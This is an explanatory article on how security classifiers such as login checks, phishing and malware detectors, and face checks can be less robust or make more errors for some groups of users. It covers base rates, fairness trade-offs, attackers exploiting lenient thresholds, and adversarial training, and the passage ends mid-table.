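# Robustness and unequal treatment of users in AI security classifiers

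## Security classifiers, their errors and the people they judge

A security classifier is a model that sorts inputs such as emails, apps, logins or faces into "allow" and "suspicious". Most people encounter several a day without noticing, such as those that filter junk email, scan the apps on a phone or check card payments. Engineers train these models on past examples of attacks and of honest use, and the models then classify new inputs in volumes that no human staff could handle. Some of their mistakes happen because attackers disguise what they send, and others because conditions have changed since engineers collected the training data. Both kinds of mistake can affect some groups of people more than others. Research on robustness deals with disguise and change, while research on fairness deals with unequal errors. Both are relevant to whether attacks and changing conditions make a classifier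 worse for some people than for others.

*Cyber Security Data Science* (2025), a comparison of machine-learning methods for catching fraud, lists detecting spam, phishing, malware, fraud and intrusions among the uses of security classifiers. (Phishing uses fake messages or websites to steal people's passwords or money; malware is harmful software.) Security classifiers are also used to tell human visitors from automated programs (bots) and to check that a face, fingerprint or login belongs to the right person.

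### How a login becomes a score

Someone who types the correct password for an account may be its owner or a thief, so many services run a second check in the background, called risk-based authentication. In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) studied such a check on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. The classifier's main inputs, or features, were the IP address and the browser's description of itself. From these the service derived the internet provider, country, operating system and type of device.

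The scoring formula came from Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, who had tested it on logins to the professional network LinkedIn. In the simplified form that Wiefling and colleagues used, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(u \mid \text{attack})}{p(u \mid \text{legitimate})} \times \prod_k \frac{p(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid u, \text{legitimate})}$$

where $u$ is the account and $x_k$ is the value of the $k$-th feature. Each term in the product divides how common a value is among all logins by how common it is in this user's own history. Say that 2% of all logins come through a certain internet provider, while 80% of Ana's do. Another login by Ana through that provider contributes a factor of 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, and pulls the score down. If the provider accounted for only 0.1% of Ana's history, the factor would be 20.

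The fraction in front divides the probability that attackers pick this account by its owner's share of all logins. Wiefling and colleagues mostly treated every account as an equally likely target. On that assumption, a person with two past logins scores ten times as high as a person with twenty, all else being equal. The version by Freeman and colleagues also multiplies in the reputation of each feature value, so an address's record of abuse can count against honest people who share that address with strangers. An address missing from a user's history would cause a division by zero, so the formula gives unseen values a small probability, which is larger for a new address at a familiar provider than for one in an unfamiliar country.

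To turn a classifier's score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which an input is treated as suspicious. Services often set two. They accept a login that scores below the lower threshold, ask for extra proof, such as a code sent by email, if it scores between the two, and refuse access if it scores above the upper one. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection describes a similar arrangement, in which machine-learning algorithms rate risk as low, medium or high and each customer organisation chooses which level triggers an additional check. One employer could therefore accept a login for which another would require extra proof.

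### Error rates and rare attacks

A classifier can make two kinds of error at any threshold. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it treats as suspicious, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it allows through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users.

Neither rate measures how often a flag is correct, which a flagged user might reasonably want to know. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, does measure this, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. For example, if 0.1% of 1,000,000 logins are attacks, a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of honest logins will flag 10,890 logins, of which only 900, or about 8%, are attacks.

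| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest logins | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The classifier raises 10,890 alarms, of which 900 are true, so precision is about 8%. More than nine in ten of the people it stops are honest. In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ (one minus the false negative rate) and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

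and when $b$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless $f$ is tiny too.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for attacks on computer networks. In the paper's example, a small installation writes a million log records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each. If a detector catches every intrusion and misjudges one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it misjudges one in 1,000, only about 2% are. The detection rate matters much less: a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions but misjudges one harmless record in 100,000 is still correct in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were guesses, but later measurements suggest that they were not wildly pessimistic. Telenor's security team knew of 87 account takeovers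 among 12.5 million successful logins, or roughly one in 144,000. Undetected takeovers would have to outnumber the known ones by more than a hundred to one for the rate to reach the 0.1% in the table above.

In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured how the base rate of phishing affects the precision of phishing website detectors. They collected about 617,000 web pages, trained several detectors and tested them on mixtures with different base rates, each time setting the threshold so that the detector caught 90% of the phishing pages. The best model had a precision of 97% when 24% of the pages were phishing, 54% when 1% were, and 16% when 0.1% were. These figures imply that the false positive rate stayed between roughly 0.5% and 0.8%, so precision fell because there were more legitimate pages for each phishing page. Much of the published work on phishing detection uses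 test sets that are half phishing, and Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in that literature to such unrealistic mixtures.

This mistake is called "base-rate neglect", and Arp and colleagues included it among ten recurring pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends that list to anyone designing an experiment. The mistake also occurs with newer kinds of classifiers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers that watch for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them ranks attacks above harmless activity quite well, scoring 0.879 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its precision is 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs are attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% are.

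All these rates are estimates from samples. A confidence interval gives the range of true values compatible with a measured rate, given the sample size. In Telenor's data, the login check would have caught 68 of the 87 known takeovers, or 78%, at one setting. The 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 86%, because there are only 87 cases. Comparing two groups takes more data. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject by Google engineers, cites the case of a fingerprint system that correctly matches 99.5% of men and 99.2% of women, and the question of how much data would make that gap believable. By a rough calculation, it would take about 5,500 independent attempts from each sex before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Attacks are rare, so a service may never collect that many cases for a small group.

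### Wrongly blocked and left unprotected

The two error rates measure two ways a security classifier can fail someone. A false positive blocks an honest person or makes them do extra work to get through, while a false negative leaves someone unprotected. In the table above, the classifier blocked or added extra work to 9,990 honest logins and missed 100 logins by thieves, so the owners of those accounts got no warning.

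These harms differ in kind and in size. Entering an extra code sent by text message takes most people seconds, though a person who has changed phone number may lose the account. A missed attack can cost someone their savings. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) points out that transactions on cryptocurrency platforms are often irreversible, so a wrongly accepted login leads directly to lost money. Kleidermacher and colleagues make a comparable distinction for face recognition on phones: mistaking a printed photo for the owner allows impersonation, whereas the opposite error usually means poor service. They also note that many studies of fairness in biometrics report only general accuracy, which combines the two errors. A group that the system blocks too often can therefore have the same accuracy as a group that it protects too little.

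Reducing unnecessary identity checks for a group of users can expose the same group to more account theft. Wiefling and colleagues found that, with the login check set to stop 99% of the better-disguised attackers, the average daily user had to prove their identity again at every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less had to do so almost every time. They explain that over a longer gap, the browser has updated or the internet address has changed. They also warn that a person surprised by a challenge after months away may be unable to complete it. They recommend a lower detection target for services whose customers log in rarely, which interrupts those customers less often but lets more thieves into their accounts.

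A security classifier can flag an attack without preventing it. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) discuss fraudsters who imitate a colleague's face or voice on a call. A detector may recognise the fake after the victim has already sent the money, or the victim may ignore the warning. Ho and colleagues propose measuring the share of attacks that the whole system stops before the victim complies, and the share of honest calls that proceed undisturbed. These measures track the harms of fraud and of disrupted honest calls more closely than the classifier's error rates do, because they include what people do after the alarm.

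In the login example, the classifier judges Ana to protect Ana herself, but in many other uses a classifier judges one person to protect a stranger.

| Use | The classifier judges | It protects | A false positive harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and face checks | the person seeking access | the account owner | the owner, locked out |
| Spam and phishing filters | the sender of an email | the recipient | the sender, and a recipient who wanted the message |
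| Malware scanners | the developer's app | the phone owner | the developer, and owners who wanted the app |
| Payment fraud checks | the person paying | the cardholder and the bank | the honest customer and the shop |
| Bot detection | the visitor to a site | the site and its other users | the human visitor, shut out |

According to Kleidermacher and colleagues, Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, estimates the probability that each app submitted to Google's store is abusive and flags those above a threshold for further action, which may include human review. If it wrongly flags apps from one country's developers more often, those developers lose business. If it misses malware that circulates mainly in one country, phone owners there lose money or data. Both are disparities, meaning differences in an error rate between user groups, but they involve different errors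 and affect different people. Someone who says only that a malware scanner is "biased against" a country could mean either one.

### Disguise and change

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the classifier err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "adversarial example" for a sample that stays similar to the original while changing the model's prediction to the one the attacker wants. A thief abroad can easily remove the features a login check finds most suspicious by renting a connection in the victim's country and setting the browser to describe itself as a popular one. Most attackers on Telenor's service did not disguise their location, and 97% of the identified attacks came from a country other than the victim's. Defending against the disguise means interrupting honest customers more often. The check had to interrupt a customer with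 twelve past logins about once in twelve logins to stop 98% of crude attackers, and once in six to stop 98% of those who faked the right country.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker, as when a new browser version comes out and, for some days, thousands of legitimate logins contain a value that isn't in any user's login history. Attackers also cause shift by constantly changing phishing pages, so Dalton and colleagues tested their detectors only on pages collected after the training pages.

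Robustness is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when someone manipulates its inputs or conditions change. If two spam filters each caught 95% of last year's spam, but one catches 93% of this year's and the other 70%, the first is more robust. A classifier can also be more robust for some people than for others. For example, a login check might have a false positive rate of 1% for owners of both new and old phones, until a software update raises it to 2% for owners of new phones and 6% for owners of old ones. This difference in how much accuracy each group loses is a robustness disparity. A test under normal conditions, such as an audit before the update, cannot reveal it.

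### Which groups, and how they come to differ

Anti-discrimination laws prohibit unfair treatment based on specific traits, such as race and gender. A security classifier can also divide people by characteristics that no such law mentions, such as the language they write in, their region, their device or their type of internet connection. Kleidermacher and colleagues asked 2,000 consumers in each of eight countries about their phones. In Kenya, 79% of those who identified their phone's price range had one costing less than about $300, against 17% in Japan. In India, 73% shared a phone with someone in the household, against 8% in Japan. In Kenya, 78% of smartphone users used accessibility features, such as larger text or a screen reader, against 7% in Germany. This last difference matters for malware detection because malicious apps often abuse the same accessibility services to watch and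 control a phone. A classifier that treated the use of these services as a warning sign could easily flag legitimate apps that far more people rely on in Kenya than in Germany.

A classifier can have different error rates for different groups even if nobody intends it and group membership is not an input. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) gives a small invented example in which a classifier decides which of six pedestrians the police should stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. It stops anyone who has a bulge in their clothing or is near a crime scene. Two of the three men are armed, and both have a bulge, so it stops both. Two of the three women are armed, but one of them has no bulge and is not near a crime scene, so it lets her pass. Gender is not an input, but the two features carry less information about armed women, so the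 false negative rate is 0% for men and 50% for women.

Leaving the sensitive trait out of a model is called "fairness through unawareness", which *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) calls a naive approach. The detector of hijacked AI agents suggests how false positive rates could differ between groups even without the trait. It flags 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Suppose a login check had those two rates, and hard cases made up a tenth of one group's honest logins and half of another's, perhaps because the second group travels or shares devices. The same rule would then produce false positive rates of about 14% for the first group and 25% for the second.

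Differences in base rate also make precision unequal, even when error rates are the same. With the error rates of the earlier login example, precision is 8% in a region where 0.1% of logins are attacks and 48% where 1% are. This is one instance of a wider conflict between measures of fairness. Anyone reporting a disparity therefore needs to specify which error rate it refers to and have data that allows the comparison. Such data is often unavailable. Telenor, for example, collected no demographic information about its customers, for privacy reasons, so its login records cannot show whether older customers faced the extra checks more often than younger ones.

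## Theory: why one classifier makes unequal errors

A classifier that applies the same rule to everyone can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. This happens if its scores separate attackers from honest users less well in one group, or if attacks are more common in one group and its flags must be equally reliable in both.

### Two groups and one threshold

In a hypothetical login check, scores for each kind of user follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Honest users average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, because group B's ordinary logins look slightly odder. Attackers average 3, whichever group's accounts they target. The service flags every score above 2.33.

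That threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of honest users in A, so with normally distributed scores the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. It is only 1.83 standard deviations above the average for honest users in B, so 3.4% of them are flagged. In both groups, attackers score below the threshold of 2.33 in 25% of cases and are missed. Honest users in B therefore get the same protection as those in A, but their false alarm rate is more than three times as high.

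The service could raise B's threshold by 0.5, to 2.83. That equalises the false positive rates, but it also lets more attackers into B's accounts.

| Thresholds | False positives, A | False positives, B | Missed attacks, A | Missed attacks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1.0% | 3.4% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.33 for A, 2.83 for B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 25% | 43% |

Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how common attacks are. If 0.1% of B's logins are attacks, then 100,000 honest logins come with about 100 attacks. The higher threshold avoids about 2,400 interruptions and allows about 18 more takeovers, or about one more takeover for every 130 interruptions avoided.

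Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, coined the term "equalized odds" for the requirement that both error rates match across groups. No pair of useful thresholds can meet it in this example. Attackers and honest users are 3 standard deviations apart in A and only 2.5 apart in B, so at any given false positive rate the check catches more attacks in A. Hardt and colleagues showed that a service can still equalise both rates by adding some randomness, but only by lowering every group's performance to that of the worst-served group. Here the service would raise A's threshold to about 2.84 and also flag roughly 0.8% of A's logins at random. A would then have the same error rates as B, with 1% false positives and 43% of attacks missed, while B's rates would stay the same.

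Hardt and colleagues see a merit in this requirement because the decision-maker can then improve its results only by learning to judge the worst-served group more accurately. That argument suits a lender, who loses money on every bad decision, better than it suits a login check, where much of the harm would fall on A's account owners because thieves would get into their accounts more often.

### What disguise does to the gap

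Now suppose attackers learn to disguise themselves, lowering their average score by 1, to 2. With the separate thresholds of 2.33 and 2.83, the share of attacks missed rises to 63% in A and 80% in B. The table also shows the effect of a drop of 2.

| Attackers' average score | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap | Detection rate in A divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 43% | 18 points | 1.3 |
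| 2 | 63% | 80% | 17 points | 1.8 |
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 6 points | 2.7 |

Whether the disguise makes the disparity worse depends on how the disparity is measured. When attackers lower their scores by 1, the gap in percentage points hardly changes, the ratio of detection rates rises from 1.3 to 1.8, and the ratio of missed attacks falls from 1.7 to 1.3. The robustness disparity also depends on the measure. Detection falls slightly more in A (38 points) than in B (36 points), but B loses a larger share of its detected attacks (64%, compared with half in A).

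All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The percentage-point gap measures the difference in the number of victims. Out of 100 attacks on each group, 17 or 18 more succeed in B, with or without the disguise. The ratio of detection rates compares how much protection each group has left. A report that gives only one of these measures can make the same attack look harmless or alarming, so it also needs to include the four underlying rates.

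With a single threshold of 2.33, the same disguise would raise missed attacks from 25% to 63% in both groups. A disparity would appear if the disguise worked better in one group. If it lowered scores by 1 in B but only by 0.5 in A, the check would miss 63% of attacks in B and 43% in A. Only experiments with adversarial inputs can show whether real classifiers behave like this.

The choice of measure matters for false positives too, because the rates are so small. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) trained fraud detectors on two artificial sets of card transactions and compared their errors for men and women. They treated a gap above 0.05, or five percentage points, as significant. With the threshold set to allow five false alarms for each fraud caught, the gap in false positive rates was not significant until they divided it by the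 larger of the two rates. Similarly, the gap in the worked example is 3.4% minus 1%, or 0.024, which is below 0.05, but dividing it by 3.4% gives 0.71, which is far above. Dividing can also flag trivial gaps, since rates of one and two in a million would give 0.5, though few people would notice the difference.

### When attacks are more common in one group

The worked example left out the base rate because neither error rate depends on it. Precision does depend on the base rate, which creates a conflict if a service wants its flags to be equally reliable for everyone.

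Take $N$ logins, of which a share $p$ are attacks ($p$ is the base rate). Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for precision. The classifier correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ attacks and wrongly flags $(1-p)N\cdot\text{FPR}$ honest logins. By the definition of precision, each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Therefore

$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} = p\,(1-\text{FNR})\,\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

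and dividing by $1-p$ gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Suppose that in each of two regions, a login check has 50% precision and misses 20% of attacks. Attacks make up 1% of logins in one region and 3% in the other.

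| Per 100,000 logins | Attacks | Caught | Honest logins flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with 1% attacks | 1,000 | 800 | 800 of 99,000 | 0.8% |
| Region with 3% attacks | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 of 97,000 | 2.5% |

Honest people in the second region face three times as many false alarms, and better software cannot change that while precision and missed attacks stay at those values. The service can only choose which measure differs between the regions. If it holds false positives at 0.8% and missed attacks at 20% in both regions, precision in the second region rises to 75%. If it holds precision at 50% and false positives at 0.8%, it must miss 74% of the attacks in the second region.

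This identity comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ and precision is equal, at least one error rate must differ between the groups. The same problem arises in fraud data, where base rates often differ between groups.

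Equal base rates remove this conflict, but they do not guarantee equal errors. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives an invented example from insurance in which a third of men's claims and a third of women's are fraudulent. The classifier wrongly flags 21% of honest men and 43% of honest women, and it misses 50% of the men's frauds and 71% of the women's. Both error rates are higher for women, so the classifier is worse at judging women's claims, and base rates cannot explain the disparity.

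Some services pass the score itself to an analyst instead of turning it into a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions, given here in terms of attacks:

- Calibration within groups: among logins with a score of 10%, 10% are attacks, and this holds in each group separately.
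- Balance for the negative class: honest logins have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: attacks have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof needs little algebra. Suppose that attacks average $x$ and honest logins average $y$ in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p = px + (1-p)y$, which rearranges to

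$$p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y.$$

If $x$ is less than 1, then $p/(1-p)$ equals $y/(1-x)$, which has the same value for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If $x$ is 1, then $y$ must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

If attacks average a score of 60% in both regions, calibration forces honest logins to average 0.4% in one region and 1.2% in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result: a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. Rare attacks make it easy to come close to the exception for equal base rates, because base rates of 1% and 3% are only two percentage points apart. The average scores of honest logins then differ by less than one percentage point, but one average is three times the other.

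### Which inequality to accept

Zafar and colleagues use the term "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in a rate of wrong decisions. They distinguish it from two ideas in anti-discrimination law. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision changes with a person's group even though nothing else about them does. Disparate impact occurs when decisions harm one group more often, whether or not the decisions are correct. They argue that disparate impact can mislead when the truth about each case is known, since a classifier may flag one group more often only because more attacks occur in that group. Security services know only part of that truth, because some takeovers are never discovered.

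The definition covers false positive and false negative rates, and the shares of flags and approvals that are wrong. Chouldechova's identity means that a service usually cannot equalise all of these across groups of users, so it has to choose which ones to equalise.

Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that honest members of a higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) applies this reasoning to people opening bank accounts online, where equal false positive rates mean no group disproportionately loses access to banking. False positives are also easier to measure than false negatives, because honest users are plentiful. But false positives can still cause unequal harm when their rates are equal. Kamalaruban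 and colleagues note that declining a payment for essential goods hurts more than declining one for a luxury.

In the worked example, however, raising B's threshold lowered the rate of interruptions for B's honest users to 1%, the same as for A's, but the classifier then missed 43% of the attacks on them. Many of them might prefer the interruptions. This objection is much weaker for account opening, where the bank bears most of the loss from a missed fraud and the honest applicant bears the loss from a refusal.

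The argument for equalising missed attacks is that someone who could lose their savings might reasonably care more about equal protection than equal convenience. Kamalaruban and colleagues include the detection rate among their measures of fraud protection, and they add a version that weights each fraud by its value. The weighting matters because a bank could catch the same share of frauds against two groups and still miss the largest ones against one of them.

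The rate of missed attacks is hard to keep equal across groups because attackers help to set it. A service can equalise it on last month's data and find it unequal next month because a new disguise works better against one group. The service may not notice, since it learns of missed attacks late or never. The attacks it does learn of may be too few to compare groups, as Telenor's known takeovers would have been. In the worked example, equal rates of missed attacks also meant more false positives in B, at 3.4% against 1% in A.

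The remaining option is to keep the meaning of a score the same in every group, so that 50% always means an even chance of an attack, and to apply one threshold to that probability. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if the meaning differed between groups, anyone using the scores would have an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently. If base rates are fixed, a single threshold on an accurate probability also minimises the total harm from errors.

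But if a score means the same probability of attack in every group, a single threshold requires different amounts of evidence for different groups. Suppose a login shows signs that are 50 times as common in attacks as in honest logins. The probability of an attack is then 34% in a region where 1% of logins are attacks, and 61% in a region where 3% are. With a threshold of 50%, the service would flag only the login from the second region. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) give an extreme example in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*. If everyone in one group has a 51% risk and everyone in another has a 49% risk, a threshold of 50% gives false positive rates of 100% and 0%. They propose accepting a gap in false positive rates only up to a chosen multiple of the gap in base rates. The multiple grows with the harm from false positives and missed attacks, and shrinks with the harm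 that people attribute to unequal errors. A service that is more worried about missed attacks would therefore allow larger gaps.

A more fundamental objection is that the rule itself affects base rates. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models people who decide whether to commit a crime by comparing the gain with the risk of punishment. They are deterred by how much guilt raises their chance of punishment, which equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If the evidence is equally informative in every group, the rule that minimises crime applies the same standard of evidence to all groups and so equalises both error rates. A rule that also counts a group's base rate against its members punishes them for something they cannot control, which weakens their incentive to obey the law.

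The result only partly applies to security. In the worked example, where the evidence is less informative about B, the rule that maximises deterrence would set thresholds of 1.5 for A and 1.75 for B. The two error rates would then be equal within each group, at 6.7% in A and 10.6% in B. False alarms would be far more common than before, because the model minimises crime and gives no separate weight to the harm of stopping honest people. The model also assumes that the potential offender and the wrongly accused belong to the same group and face the same choice. That assumption fits a customer tempted to make a false insurance claim better than a thief who breaks into a stranger's account, because the thief does not care how often the owner is locked out.

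So the case for equal false positive rates is strongest where the classifier judges one person to protect another, as in account opening or spam filtering. In a login check, the service has to weigh false positives against false negatives within each group.

### Separate thresholds and attackers who exploit them

Setting a threshold for each group is the simplest way to equalise one error rate, because it doesn't require retraining the model. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022), for example, gave an online fraud detector a custom threshold for each country. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to classifiers that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. These classifiers are more likely to mislabel human writing as machine-written when the text is short. The paper divided texts by length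 and writing style and set 15 thresholds. Across nine detectors and three datasets, this lowered accuracy by just 0.003%, but it reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, measured on the average of the two error rates, by only 12%.

Zafar and colleagues object that separate thresholds require the service to use each person's group to classify them. That information may be unavailable for privacy reasons, and using it may violate laws against disparate treatment. They instead limit the difference in error rates between groups during training, so the finished classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input.

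Attackers can exploit the lenient threshold of 2.83 for group B. If the service infers a user's group from the browser's language or the type of connection, a thief can copy those signs, and missed attacks on A's accounts then rise from 25% to 43% as well. If the service uses something harder to fake, such as an age it verified at registration, the thief can still choose to attack B's accounts. The text detectors have a similar weakness, since anyone can shorten a text.

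This argument became prominent in airport security. *Carnival Booth*, a 2002 paper by Chakrabarti and Strauss, argued that selecting passengers for extra searches by profile is less secure than selecting them at random. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless trial flights, see which ones are not selected, and use those members for the real attack. Martonosi and Barnett replied with a simple model in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006).

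In their example, ordinary screening catches 20% of attackers, the extra search catches 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting a given terrorist for the extra search. The terrorist attacks only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without testing the system, the terrorist has a 41% chance of success and attacks. A trial flight reveals which search to expect, and the terrorist gives up if it is the extra one, which leaves only a 15% chance of success. Testing therefore lowers the chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32%, which is the 40% chance of facing ordinary screening times the 80% chance of getting through it.

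Martonosi and Barnett also doubt that terrorist groups have an endless supply of members whose ratings are independent of one another. By their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack after trial flights would be 51% with two such members and 74% with five. An online criminal may have thousands of stolen accounts and can usually test a login or payment check cheaply and with little risk of arrest, so both replies are weaker online than at an airport.

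Their third reply is more convincing. Ordinary screening applies to everyone, so improving it works against attackers whom the profile misses, and they found that this can reduce risk more than an equal improvement in profiling. The online equivalent is to protect every account regardless of its score, or to get better information about the group that the classifier judges poorly. If a new feature lowered the average score of B's honest users to 0 and left attackers at 3, one threshold of 2.33 would give 1% false positives and 25% missed attacks in both groups, so attackers would have no lenient group to imitate.

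This objection also applies to rules other than separate thresholds, because almost any rule treats somebody leniently. A single threshold on the probability of an attack requires more evidence in regions with few attacks, so thieves have a reason to route their logins through those regions. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) shows that even a rule that treats similar individuals alike, without reference to groups, gives people a reason to imitate those it has already accepted. The objection is stronger when attackers gain more leniency and can more easily copy the signs that earn it.

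Countering imitation with a stricter rule for everyone can itself create a disparity, because honest people also adapt to security checks, for example by registering a new phone, and some can do so more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models two groups that can alter their features to gain acceptance, where doing so is harder for one group. Under any single rule that no other rule improves on, the only people wrongly accepted are in the group that can adapt more easily, and the only people wrongly rejected are in the other group. Training a classifier to treat groups equally does not reliably prevent such disparities. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) shows that when people alter their features strategically, a classifier trained this way can become less fair than an ordinary one.

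## Experiments with adversarial inputs

Researchers test whether altered inputs fool a classifier more often for some groups than others by changing the inputs and counting the new mistakes in each group. Much of this work uses images because a program can change a picture by a tiny, measurable amount.

### Measuring robustness by group

Researchers first set a limit on how much the attack may change any input. A common limit for images lets each colour value in each pixel move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that people can hardly see. An attack program then searches within this limit for a change that causes the classifier to make a mistake.

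Suppose a face check gives the correct result for 950 of 1,000 people in group A and 900 of 1,000 in group B. Under attack, it is still correct for 855 of those people in A and 630 in B, so the attack has flipped 10% of the correct decisions in A and 30% in B. These flip rates isolate the robustness disparity because they exclude people the classifier misjudged before the attack. Accuracy under attack, 85.5% in A and 63% in B, combines the disparity that existed before the attack with the one the attack added.

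Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, gave this comparison a formal definition. It relies on the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from inputs that get another. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest boundary, or the smallest change that would flip the decision. For a group $P$ and a budget $\tau$, the disparity is

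$$RB(P,\tau) = \big|\Pr(d(x)>\tau \mid x\in P,\ \text{correct}) - \Pr(d(x)>\tau \mid x\notin P,\ \text{correct})\big|.$$

In the face check, 90% of the correct decisions for group A and 70% of those for group B lie further than $\tau$ from the boundary, so the disparity is 0.2. A gap at one value of $\tau$ may disappear at another, so Nanda and colleagues also compared groups across all values at once. They call a marked difference "robustness bias".

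Nanda and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two classifiers that label every input correctly, so an audit of accuracy would show no difference between them. With the same attack budget, an attacker can flip the predictions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other on one classifier, but for 30% of each subgroup on the second.

Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary in a large neural network, so the researchers estimated it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary can be no further away than the change that crossed it. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, gives a lower bound for the averaged classifier. The researchers checked both methods on a simple model whose boundary they could calculate, using 151 groups of images defined by class, gender or race. The attacks correctly identified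 whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases. Smoothing did so in 101, or about two thirds, when guessing would be right about half the time.

They then tested neural networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph. On UTKFace, a collection of face photos labeled by age, gender and race, every network was less robust for Black people and for people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for Asian people and for children under 15. For people aged 15 to 25 or over 60, the result depended on the network. Some of the differences came from the networks' initial training on a general image collection, before they were trained on faces.

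These results show that robustness can differ between groups of people, and that the difference depends on both the data and the choice of model. They do not measure how large the difference would be in a face check that unlocks a phone. Nanda and colleagues describe guessing age from a face as a flawed task, which they used only as a demonstration.

### Adversarial training and its uneven benefits

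The main defence against small alterations is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples with known answers.
2. For each example, search within the budget for the change that makes the model most wrong. The usual search takes several small steps, each in the direction that raises the error fastest, and trims any change that exceeds the budget.
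3. Adjust the model so that it does better on the altered examples.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

In symbols, training looks for the model $f$ that achieves

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $\epsilon$ is the budget, $y$ is the right answer and $L$ measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

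*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) found that this defence helps some classes of image far more than others. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with the same number of images in each of its ten classes.

| Training | Automobiles, ordinary | Automobiles, attacked | Cats, ordinary | Cats, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% correct | 0% | 89% | 0% |
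| Adversarial | 93% | 67% | 65% | 17% |

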